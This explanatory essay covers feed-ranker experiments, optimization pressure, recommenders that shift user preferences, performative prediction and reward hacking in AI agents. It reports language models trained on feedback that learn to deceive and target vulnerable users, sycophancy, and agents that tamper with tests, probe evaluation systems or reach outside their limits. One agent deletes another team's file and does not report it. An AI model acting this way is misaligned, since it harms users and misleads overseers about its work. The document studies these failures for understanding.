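Audits of a company's ranker leave some doubt about whether engagement is to blame, because outsiders can't see or control everything the ranker does. Bluesky, a smaller social network, lets anyone build a feed, so researchers led by William Brady of Northwestern University built their own engagement-based ranker there, modelled on those of the large platforms. According to Northwestern's summary, *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, they randomly assigned 2,000 Bluesky users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 American presidential election. One feed used the engagement-based ranker, another was chronological, and the third reduced the influence of very frequent and extreme posters.

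Moral outrage and political content were about 37 per cent more common in the engagement-based feed than in the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80 per cent more common afterwards. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives a lower figure of 57.3 per cent for political posts after the election. Nobody had programmed the ranker to promote outrage, so this is good evidence that optimising for engagement can be enough to make it do so.

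Kellogg Insight reports that hardly any participants engaged with toxic or outraged posts, and that the engagement-based feed didn't significantly change how they posted, liked or shared. A small group writes most of the extreme posts and responds to them, and the ranker spreads those posts to everyone else. So a feed can diverge from a user's wishes even if that user never engages with extreme posts. Epstein and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the likes and reposts a post received across X matched users' values less well than the users' own likes and reposts did.

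It is harder to establish whether such feeds change people's opinions. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 American users of X to use a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' attitudes to policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25.2 per cent of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect, and neither switch affected polarization, meaning how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

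Gauthier and colleagues plausibly attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithmic feed led people to follow more conservative activists, and people usually keep following these accounts after returning to a chronological feed. The asymmetry could also arise because the two groups differed to begin with. Only 1,206 participants had been using the chronological feed, which isn't X's default, and people who choose it may react differently to what they see. Reweighting the groups to match in age, education and similar traits didn't remove the asymmetry, but it can't rule out differences in personality.

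The same explanation might account for some well-known null results. During the 2020 election, academics working with Meta moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. According to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), these users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes and polarization didn't detectably change. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown* notes that attitudes also didn't change when the researchers reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources.

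If most of these users had already chosen whom to follow with a ranker's help, switching the ranker off would come too late to show its effect. But the studies also differed in platform, year and questions, and nobody has run the switch-on experiment on Facebook. The Meta studies and the X experiment both found no effect on polarization.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tried replacing the companies' rankings with better ones instead of chronological order. Their study had 9,386 participants and ran from September 2024 to February 2025. A browser extension altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of five groups, while a control group kept the default rankings. One new ranking added news from reliable sources, and another favoured compassionate or reasoned posts and moved insults and outrage down.

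On average, the five rankers lowered an index of polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. This is a very small change, though it includes a fall of about 1.5 points in the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties on a 100-point scale. That gap has widened by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the fall would undo about two and a half years of widening. Stray and colleagues compare it with a ten-day experiment on X by Tiziano Piccardi and others, who moved hostile political posts down the feed and found a reduction of 2.1 points. The new rankers had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for political violence.

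These experiments change the feeds of only a few thousand people, so they can't measure what happens when writers learn what a ranker rewards and produce more of it. That could make the total effect of engagement ranking larger than the experiments suggest. Stray and colleagues also couldn't alter feeds on phones, where most people use social media. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), however, argue in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* that people overestimate both how much problematic content the average user sees and how far algorithms are responsible for it. They also dispute that social media is a primary cause of polarization. The experiments don't contradict them, because a feed can contain more outrage than its reader would choose and still have little effect on national polarization.

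### Whose intentions count

A platform's defender could object that none of this is misalignment, because the company wanted engagement and built a ranker that increased it. On this view, the ranker is like Allstate's pricing tool, which did what its owner planned, and critics should object to the company's plan instead of the ranker.

Much of the evidence supports the claim that recommender systems increase engagement, as their owners intend. In Twitter's internal tests, people spent more time on the platform with engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching to X's algorithm raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Meta's users spent less time on Facebook and Instagram without those platforms' algorithms.

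But engagement is also a proxy for what the platform's owner wants. Epstein and colleagues say that platforms have the larger goal of keeping their users, and hope to achieve it by learning what people value from how they engage. Angry replies can raise the engagement score without serving that goal. After the study appeared, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said that the part of the ranker that predicted replies had been the biggest cause of "ragebait", posts designed to provoke anger. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Bier as saying that the company had recently given predicted replies to friends' posts 15 times more weight, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Bier gave no data, but the company evidently saw ragebait as a fault to correct.

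Stray and colleagues found another sign that a company's ranker can fail to achieve what the company wants. Their new rankers reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, as one would expect if the companies had already tuned their own rankers to maximise that time. But time on X rose by 0.32 minutes. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, speculates that X had become so infuriating that the other rankers were a relief, but quotes Stray as saying that the researchers don't know the reason. Desktop time is also only a rough measure of what a company wants, which presumably includes revenue and phone use.

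Even a ranker that served its owner perfectly could be misaligned with its users. Allstate used its pricing tool on its customers, but people who read a feed use the ranker themselves, and platforms present it to them as a way to find posts they want to see. *The Missing Link* describes this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts for another but has different incentives. The paper also cautions that engagement ranking isn't necessarily misaligned with all of its users' interests, and users' slight overall preference for the tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking supports this.

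Alignment with society is harder to define, because a society has no single intention. Many people would count lower polarization as an improvement, but whether a shift towards conservative opinions is a harm depends on one's politics. A platform's owner could also have intended the shift. Gauthier and colleagues say that the effects they found depend on the owner's preferences, although a study of Twitter from before Elon Musk bought it also found that its ranker favoured right-wing content. People outside the company can't always tell whether such an effect is an unwanted by-product or a deliberate policy.

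The experiments often point in different directions for these three parties.

| Change to the feed | Owner | Users | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological to algorithmic on X (Gauthier and colleagues) | More engagement | No significant change in well-being | More conservative attitudes; no change in polarization |
| Engagement-based feed instead of one that limits extreme posters, on Bluesky (Northwestern University) | Users' own posting, liking and sharing not significantly different | Less enjoyment after the election | More outrage and toxic content |
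| Default to new rankers on Facebook and Reddit (Stray and colleagues) | Less time spent | Slightly worse experiences, averaged over all three platforms | Slightly less polarization, averaged likewise |
| Default to new rankers on X (Stray and colleagues) | More time spent | As above | As above |

Serving users better can also conflict with what seems good for society. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed that ranked tweets by each person's stated preferences. It contained less anger and less partisan hostility than the engagement-based feed, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without partisan hostility greatly reduced that hostility without giving people more content from their own side. This suggests that the conflict depends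 partly on how the feed is designed, though the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person.

### What the results show about goals

These studies measured what rankers showed people and how people responded. None of them tested whether a ranker has an internal goal, and their findings can be explained without one. A program that accurately predicts replies, multiplies the predictions by a large weight and sorts posts by the result will promote infuriating posts whether or not any part of it aims to make people angry.

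Bier's account of the change at X weakly suggests that the ranker was not seeking anger for its own sake. If it had learned to do so, as the CoinRun agent learned to run to the end of the level, the tendency might have persisted after the weights changed. Instead, ragebait apparently fell sharply as soon as the score rewarded it less, as one would expect if the anger came from the weights. However, this evidence rests on one executive's statement about a recent change.

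A better test would keep the weights fixed and block one route to engagement, for example by hiding posts that insult the user's party. If the ranker only showed the next-best posts, prediction and sorting would explain its behaviour. If over time it steered users towards new subjects that made them easier to provoke, it would look more like an agent. Researchers have produced similar steering in simulated recommenders, but the field experiments on real platforms weren't designed to detect it.

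The results still count against treating misalignment as a problem specific to generative AI. Feed rankers are predictive systems, and they competently deliver something many of their users don't want. Replacing one with a sequence model that generates the codes of recommended posts would make the system's design generative. But if the company trained the new model on the same replies and gave them the same weight, the training would still favor recommending the insult over the holiday photograph.

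## Optimization pressure and what training rewards

When X gave more weight to predicted replies to friends' posts, ragebait apparently fell sharply. The company had changed what the ranker's score counted, but the ranker was still a predictive system with the same kind of output. Optimization pressure describes how a score like this shapes a system. Its strength is how hard training or search selects for a high score, and its span is how many of an output's consequences count towards that score.

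A company that writes two versions of an advertisement and keeps the higher-scoring one selects weakly, while a company that writes 10,000 versions selects strongly. In reinforcement learning, designers set part of the span with a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1. The learner then tries to maximise

r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

where r_t is the reward at step t. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and researchers call the learner myopic. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still counts for about 37 per cent of its value.

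Strength and span can vary separately. Pretraining a language model applies very strong selection over a very short span. It adjusts the model on an enormous amount of text, but the loss depends only on the probability the model gave to each actual next token. It does not depend on whether the text would persuade or anger a reader.

### A predictor that makes its own task easier

Changing span while keeping the model, the task and the loss the same would isolate its effect. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) designed a very small prediction problem for this purpose in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, which they call a unit test, the programmers' term for a simple check of one part of a program.

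At each step, the learner predicts two numbers, y₁ and y₂. It has no inputs, so it can only learn a fixed prediction for each. Both numbers come from bell-shaped distributions centred on zero:

y₁ ~ N(0, sσ²)

y₂ ~ N(0, 1)

The second figure in each bracket is the variance. The hidden state s is 0 if the learner's previous prediction for y₂ was above 0.5, and 1 otherwise. When s is 0, y₁ has no variance, so it is always zero and easy to predict.

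Writing ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ for the predictions, the expected squared error at each step is

sσ² + ŷ₁² + 1 + ŷ₂²

The honest prediction is zero for both numbers, which gives the lowest possible error on the current step. Predicting just above 0.5 for y₂ adds about 0.25 to the current error but removes σ² from the expected error on the next step. If σ² is 1, a learner that always predicts zeros has an expected error of 2 per step, and one that always predicts just above 0.5 for y₂ has an expected error of about 1.25. For a learner with discount factor γ, the distortion reduces total discounted error when γσ² is greater than 0.25.

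Ordinary training doesn't find this trick. It changes ŷ₂ according to the slope of the current error, which is 2ŷ₂ on average, so it keeps pushing the prediction back towards zero. Distorting the prediction reduces only the next step's error, and training treats the state at that step as fixed. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive to distort the prediction is present but hidden from the learner.

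They then added an outer loop, a second process that selects among learners while each one still trains as before. They used population-based training, a method for tuning settings such as the learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment is. Many learners train in parallel. After each interval of a set number of steps, the method ranks them by performance, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly varies the settings. In this test, they measured performance by the squared error on the interval's last step.

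By that step, a learner that happened to predict above 0.5 for y₂ on the previous step has an easier task, so it is more likely to be among the best fifth. The copies inherit its predictions as well as its settings. The loss has not changed, but selection now favours learners that distort their predictions.

Learners without an outer loop almost never acted on the hidden incentive, while those with population-based training and a large population often did. Larger populations made this failure more common because they were more likely to contain an unusual learner worth copying. Shorter intervals between rounds of selection also made it more common because the outer loop selected more often.

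In a second test, reinforcement learning agents with γ set to 0 played a version of the prisoner's dilemma, each against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered an agent's reward by half a point immediately and raised it by a full point on the next step, so an agent that maximized only its immediate reward should always defect. Agents trained without an outer loop did so, but those trained with population-based training often cooperated.

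This happened even when the outer loop acted after every step, and so could not have been adding up rewards over time. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop instead picked up a correlation between cooperation and reward, because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago, so its current reward tends to be higher. A related flaw appeared without any outer loop in Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action. In 10 of 30 runs, agents meant to be myopic learned to cooperate most of the time, though only after the researchers gave them a specially chosen starting state and an artificial first memory. Setting the discount factor to zero therefore does not quite guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

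The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves the learners among several copies of the environment. A learner that distorts its prediction then gains no advantage over its rivals, because the next step becomes easier for whichever learner takes its place. Context swapping brought the results of both tests close to those of ordinary training. The main exception was in the second test, where agents in populations of ten with the shortest interval still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

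These tests are artificial. The designers supplied an easy way to influence the future and rewarded its use, so the tests can't show how often real predictors have such an opportunity. But they do separate the effect of the span of selection from that of the type of output. In the first test, the same predictor gave honest or distorted forecasts depending on how its developers selected it, although it produced two numbers and used the same loss in both cases.

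### Simulated recommenders that change their users

Krueger and colleagues also tested a slightly more realistic case, in which a small neural network learned, by ordinary supervised learning, to predict which of ten types of article a user would click. Users became more interested in the types of article they were shown, and they came back more often when what they saw interested them. The network could therefore become more accurate by predicting its users better or by ending up with users who were easier to predict.

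Population-based training that selected for accuracy improved the predictions faster than ordinary training did. It also changed the mix of users and their interests faster, and changed their interests more overall. The extra change appeared only in networks with accuracy above 60 per cent. At low accuracies, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training. Apparently, a learner had to be fairly good at the task before it could benefit from changing the task.

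Context swapping had no significant effect on how much the users changed under population-based training, and without population-based training it mainly made learning harder. The researchers think it suits this environment badly because the copies drift apart and soon need different recommendations. The results held only if the users started out roughly evenly mixed and their interests changed more slowly than the mix.

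A company could run an outer loop without calling it one, for example by testing several versions of a ranker for a month and keeping the one whose users visit most. This process selects for anything that makes users visit more, including changes in the users themselves, even though each version may have learned only to predict the next click.

Reinforcement learning can directly train a recommender to optimize over a long span. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) describes a simulated recommender that made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. Its reward was the number of clicks. A strongly left-wing user, for example, started with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance for each of the other two. Seeing an article from the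 opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75 per cent chance.

Showing this user a right-wing article therefore loses the recommender an average of 0.3 clicks. If it later recommends 15 left-wing articles, it recovers the loss as long as the provocation raises the user's chance of clicking each one by more than two percentage points. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click would never show this user the right-wing article.

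The recommender with the long span learned to polarize partisan users. For left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the sequence on centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's politics. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing articles, which made the user more likely to click left-wing ones, and in the second half it mostly returned to left-wing articles. It did the reverse for right-wing users. The simulation gave it no way to polarize centrists, so it recommended what they already liked. It used the same three stages on partisan users who weren't part of its training.

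Kasirzadeh and Evans define a recommender as exploiting user tampering if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned if recommendations couldn't affect users' preferences. The definition doesn't require the system to have a concept of preferences, and it can apply to a program with only three possible outputs.

Manipulation earned the recommender surprisingly little extra reward. A crude policy that recommended sources at random for the first third of the sequence, then stuck with whichever had done best, earned similar rewards. Yet training produced a manipulative policy each time the researchers repeated it. This is worrying because it suggests that a company could adopt a harmful policy for a small gain, but it also means that a safer policy need not reduce engagement much.

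It is unclear how far this applies to real platforms. The researchers built the polarizing effect into their simulated users, and they used a simple form of Q-learning because it is guaranteed to converge on the best policy. Real systems use approximate methods that might miss such a strategy.

### Long and short spans compared

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares spans more directly. Its simulated users gradually adopted preferences that the available content could satisfy more easily, an idea taken from economics. Users with some preferences also chose more predictably, which let a recommender get more engagement from them. One recommender learned to maximise immediate engagement, and another learned to maximise engagement over the whole sequence.

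Manipulation cannot be detected from engagement, because a recommender that completely replaced someone's tastes would score well as long as the person enjoyed the result. Carroll and colleagues therefore also estimated how much each user would have valued the chosen items under their original preferences, and under the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. Random recommendations were a rough substitute for having no recommender. They then trained two more recommenders with a score that combined engagement and these two measures. Higher figures in the table are better.

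| How the chosen items are valued | Short-sighted | Long-run | Short-sighted, combined score | Long-run, combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By users' preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| By their original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By their preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

When engagement was the only goal, the long-run recommender's total across the three measures was 35 per cent lower than the short-sighted one's. The long-run recommender did better on engagement, so the gap was much larger on the other two measures, which add up to about 4.0 for the short-sighted recommender and −1.2 for the long-run one. The long-run recommender's users ended up choosing things they would originally have valued at slightly below zero.

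The short-sighted recommender pushed users' preferences in the same direction, though less far. Optimizing over a short span removes the reward for manipulation, but the system can still change people because they respond to what they see.

In the last column, where the score included the other two measures, the recommender with the long span did best of all, with a sum of 16.05 against 12.90 for the short-span version. More optimization pressure therefore improved results under the better score, though it had worsened them under the bad one. This is an argument for fixing the score before lengthening the span, although the recommender did well partly because the researchers trained and judged it on the same measures.

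They also chose settings in which a long-run recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate, and they acknowledged that real settings may differ. They wrote that nobody had yet measured how much harmful preference manipulation occurs in practice, even though recommenders trained for long-run engagement were becoming more common.

### Language models trained for approval

Chatbots can learn much the same strategy from users' approval. A pretrained language model already has some ability to manipulate people because it imitates novels and other texts that contain examples of manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes this as the simplest way a model could become manipulative, and notes that developers would find manipulation hard to filter out because it can be subtle. A model that only imitates text will manipulate only where manipulation fits the context,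 but training on human feedback can reward manipulation wherever it wins approval.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams and Carroll used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users, the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The models reliably learned extreme ways of winning approval, including manipulation and deception. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

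The strategy resembles that of the simulated news recommender, which also identified the type of user and then manipulated them or not depending on that type. The language models wrote sentences and the recommender picked from three sources, but both scored higher when certain users reacted in a certain way. The language models' users were also simulated, so the result shows what this kind of training can produce, but not how often it does so with real customers.

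Targeting makes the problem hard to notice. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable and an inspector reads conversations with 50 users chosen at random, there is about a 36 per cent chance that none of the 50 is vulnerable. An average over all users would hardly change, since 98 per cent of conversations would look normal. A company might catch the problem only by testing the model on people it has reason to think are vulnerable.

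Sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, is a milder result of the same pressure. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so a model can gain approval by agreeing. Hadshar's review included an early sign of this in language models that gave more flattering answers after more training on human feedback. A model rewarded for completed sales could likewise gain by exaggerating a product's merits, unless the score also accounts for customers who regret buying it.

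Approval-based training can score each answer separately, so that the model gains nothing by using one answer to make a user more receptive to the next. The model can still gain by making a false answer sound right, because its score depends partly on the user's immediate reaction, which pretraining doesn't take into account.

### Why strong selection defeats a reward model

In this kind of training, a reward model scores outputs in place of human judges. On its own, it only returns a number. The risk begins when developers train another model to get high scores from it.

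A reward model's scores can be wrong for two reasons. First, people may have misjudged the answers it learned from. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* gives the example of authoritative language that leads people to approve incorrect answers. A reward model that learns to give such answers high scores has predicted its labels correctly, but its target is bad in the same way as the health-risk score's. Second, the model can make errors of its own, especially on answers unlike any it saw in training, and another system can exploit those errors.

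Strong selection tends to find both kinds of error. The simplest form of selection is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose, as an invented example, that the quality of ordinary answers follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the reward model measures it perfectly. One answer in 1,000, however, contains a confident fabrication. Its real quality is −2, but the reward model gives it a score of 6, higher than practically any ordinary answer. The chance that at least one of n answers contains a fabrication is

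1 − 0.999ⁿ

and if one does, it wins.

| Answers to choose from | Chance that the winner is a fabrication | Average score of the winner | Average real quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 5.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 6.0 | −2.0 |

The score rises steadily down the table, but real quality rises only at first, then falls below that of an answer picked at random. Researchers call this over-optimization. The reward model in this example scores 999 answers in 1,000 correctly, so it would do very well on an ordinary accuracy test. That accuracy hardly matters when choosing among 10,000 answers, because the choice depends almost entirely on the answers the model scores incorrectly.

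Reinforcement learning can have the same effect without generating thousands of answers to each question. Whenever a fabrication happens to get a high score, training makes similar answers more likely, so an answer that was once one in a thousand can become common. A standard precaution is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

training score = reward − β × (distance from the original model)

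The distance measures how much the probabilities of the model's answers have changed, and β sets how heavily that change is penalized. A large β limits over-optimization but also limits what the model can learn from the feedback. The penalty weakens the selection but doesn't correct the reward model, which would still give the fabrication a 6.

Over-optimization therefore involves both kinds of AI. The generative model produces the bad answers, but it learns them from the errors of the reward model, which is predictive. The same reward model would do much less damage if its owner only used it to choose between two drafts. The damage depends on how strongly training optimizes the generative model for the reward model's scores, so labelling one model safe and the other dangerous would miss the cause.

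### Rewards for finishing tasks

Developers also train language models on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that passes tests. This training has no reward model to fool, but the language model may be able to tamper with the tests. Researchers usually call this reward hacking, a near-synonym of specification gaming. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that agents write the expected answers into their code and tamper with the tests. Sometimes they do so despite instructions not to, even while referring to those instructions in their reasoning.

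Such a reward covers everything the agent does before the check. That might be hundreds of steps, and any step that affects the final result can affect the reward. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests models from several developers on chains of tasks that offer natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, inferring the answer from nearby data or altering the functions that evaluate the work. According to MIRI, Thaman found that in 72 per cent of reward-hacking episodes the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

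When a model cheats on a test, that is only indirect evidence of what its training rewarded. The model isn't being trained during the test, so it gets no reward for a high score. It may have learned to cheat because training rewarded cheating, but it could also have misunderstood the rules or copied something people do.

In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models hacking tasks with limits on what they could do, and counted any attempt to get round those limits as cheating. Every model it tested cheated. One task was impossible because of a configuration mistake, and the model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems.

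The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates from 475 runs per model, including 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 per cent for GPT-5.5, 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. The differences among the three OpenAI models are small enough to be chance. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and inferred that the details of training, including alignment training, matter a good deal. This is a reasonable guess, but AISI did not test it, because it compared finished models without varying their training.

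Instructions also affect how often models cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models the same 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating. The strictest instructions listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. They reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, with no change to any model's training.

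Stricter instructions reduced cheating overall, but four models cheated more under them, and eight still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest ones. The cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the systems that ran the test, so a rule against one way of getting a high score can leave others open.

Kouremetis contrasts these figures with earlier audits of hacking tests, one of which found cheating in only 0.3 per cent of logs. The audits used different models and denominators, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the contrast suggests that a low published rate may partly reflect how closely anyone checked for cheating.

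### The spread among generative agents

The widest comparison so far is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI models. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, and had results for 20 models at launch. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, assigned to free space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

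| Model or group | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four models whose parameters anyone can download | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

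All of these are generative systems working as agents on the same tasks, yet the highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. The estimates are imprecise, but not by enough to explain that gap. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so its exact rank means little. Faisal also reports that Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, under a written policy on conflicts of interest, although it sells private tests to AI developers.

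All of these models are generative, so that label can't help anyone choose among them. The developer's name is also a poor guide, since Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent. Something other than the category must explain most of this variation, and what each developer rewarded in training is an obvious candidate.

Gray Swan measures behaviour, however, and does not identify its cause. The models differ in size, training data, safety training and general ability. A model might cheat rarely because its reward was harder to game, because it had extra training against cheating, or because it was skilled enough to finish the tasks honestly. Successive models from one company, such as Claude Opus 5 (14.1 per cent) and Claude Opus 5.5 (4.1 per cent), make a closer comparison, but a company usually changes many things between versions.

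The tracker also contains no predictive systems, so it can't show whether generative ones cheat more on average. A matched comparison would require a scoring system that could influence its own evaluation, like the small predictor in Krueger and colleagues' first test.

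## Predictions that change what they predict

Many scoring systems already affect the outcomes they are evaluated against, because people act on the scores. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because it thinks they are likely to default. The higher payments then make default more likely.

A prediction can also make itself false. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes a navigation app that sends everyone leaving a concert down the same side road, which then fills up and is no longer the fastest route. Some American school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate, and want to make those predictions false by helping the students graduate.

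### What retraining settles on

Ordinary supervised learning assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution D. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with D(θ), the distribution that results from using a model with parameters θ. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's loss on an example Z, there are two ways to define the best model:

θ_stable = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] when Z comes from D(θ_stable)

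θ_optimal = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] when Z comes from D(θ)

A performatively stable model has the lowest loss when all models are compared on the data that its own use produces. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is tested on the data that its own use would produce. A model can therefore be optimal partly because its use makes the world easier to predict.

Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining, which means using a model, collecting new data, fitting a new model and repeating. If this process settles, it settles on a stable model, meaning one that retraining leaves unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it settles if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point) and the data don't change too much when the model changes. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. A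 navigation app that always recommended last night's faster road could send drivers back and forth between two roads indefinitely.

An optimal model is usually much harder to find than a stable one. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that a company can find a stable model by reacting to the data it gets, but to find an optimal one it must know how the world would respond to every model it might use.

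Suppose a website publishes a forecast p that a concert will sell out, and a higher forecast makes more people hurry to buy tickets. The true probability q is

q = 0.4 + 0.3p

If the website starts with a forecast of 0.5, 55 per cent of such concerts sell out. It retrains and publishes 0.55, and 56.5 per cent sell out. With further retraining, the forecast soon settles at about 0.571, the solution to p = 0.4 + 0.3p. This forecast is both stable and calibrated, since about 57.1 per cent of the concerts sell out.

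But it doesn't have the lowest expected squared error, which is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q) = 0.4 − 0.5p + 0.4p²

The term (p − q)² measures how far the forecast is from the truth. The term q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the event is, and it shrinks as q moves away from 0.5. The total is lowest when p is 0.625.

| Forecast | True probability | Error from misstating it | Unpredictability | Expected squared error |
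|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.571 (stable) | 0.571 | 0 | 0.24490 | 0.24490 |
| 0.625 (optimal) | 0.5875 | 0.00141 | 0.24234 | 0.24375 |

The optimal forecast overstates the chance of a sell-out by almost four percentage points. This makes the event slightly more predictable, which reduces error by more than the misstatement adds. The gain is only about half of 1 per cent, but a process that selected strongly for low error would still favour the false forecast.

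### Medical models that look accurate and do harm

A model can be stable and still cause harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because of the side effects, the hospital decides to treat only those likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it was helping.

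The figures below are invented, with half the patients having one kind of tumour and half the other. The last row gives the AUC, a common measure of accuracy. It is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen survivor a better prognosis than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half.

| | Before the hospital used the model | After |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
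| Survival with fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Survival overall | 50% | 40% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The model looks more accurate after the change because patients with a poor prognosis now do even worse. Someone monitoring only the AUC would conclude that the model was working well.

The proof covers a simple setting in which the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, the model divides patients into two groups that are then treated differently, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the hospital uses the model to reserve treatment for patients with a good prognosis, and the treatment doesn't make either group worse off, the AUC can't fall. Using the model this way does harm if it takes treatment away from a group that was benefiting. But if the hospital previously treated no one, a higher AUC means that the newly treated patients are living longer. Interpreting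 the AUC therefore requires knowing how doctors treated patients before.

Another check, calibration, would reveal the problem here. A model is calibrated if, among patients given a 40 per cent chance of survival, about 40 per cent survive. In the example, only 20 per cent of those patients survive after the change. But calibration can also be poor because the model helped patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after a hospital uses it can't have improved anyone's outcome, because treatment either stayed the same or changed only for patients on whom it had no effect.

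*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of misleadingly poor calibration. If a model warns that a patient's blood pressure will soon drop dangerously, doctors may give fluids and prevent the drop. The model then appears to overestimate risk because its warnings worked.

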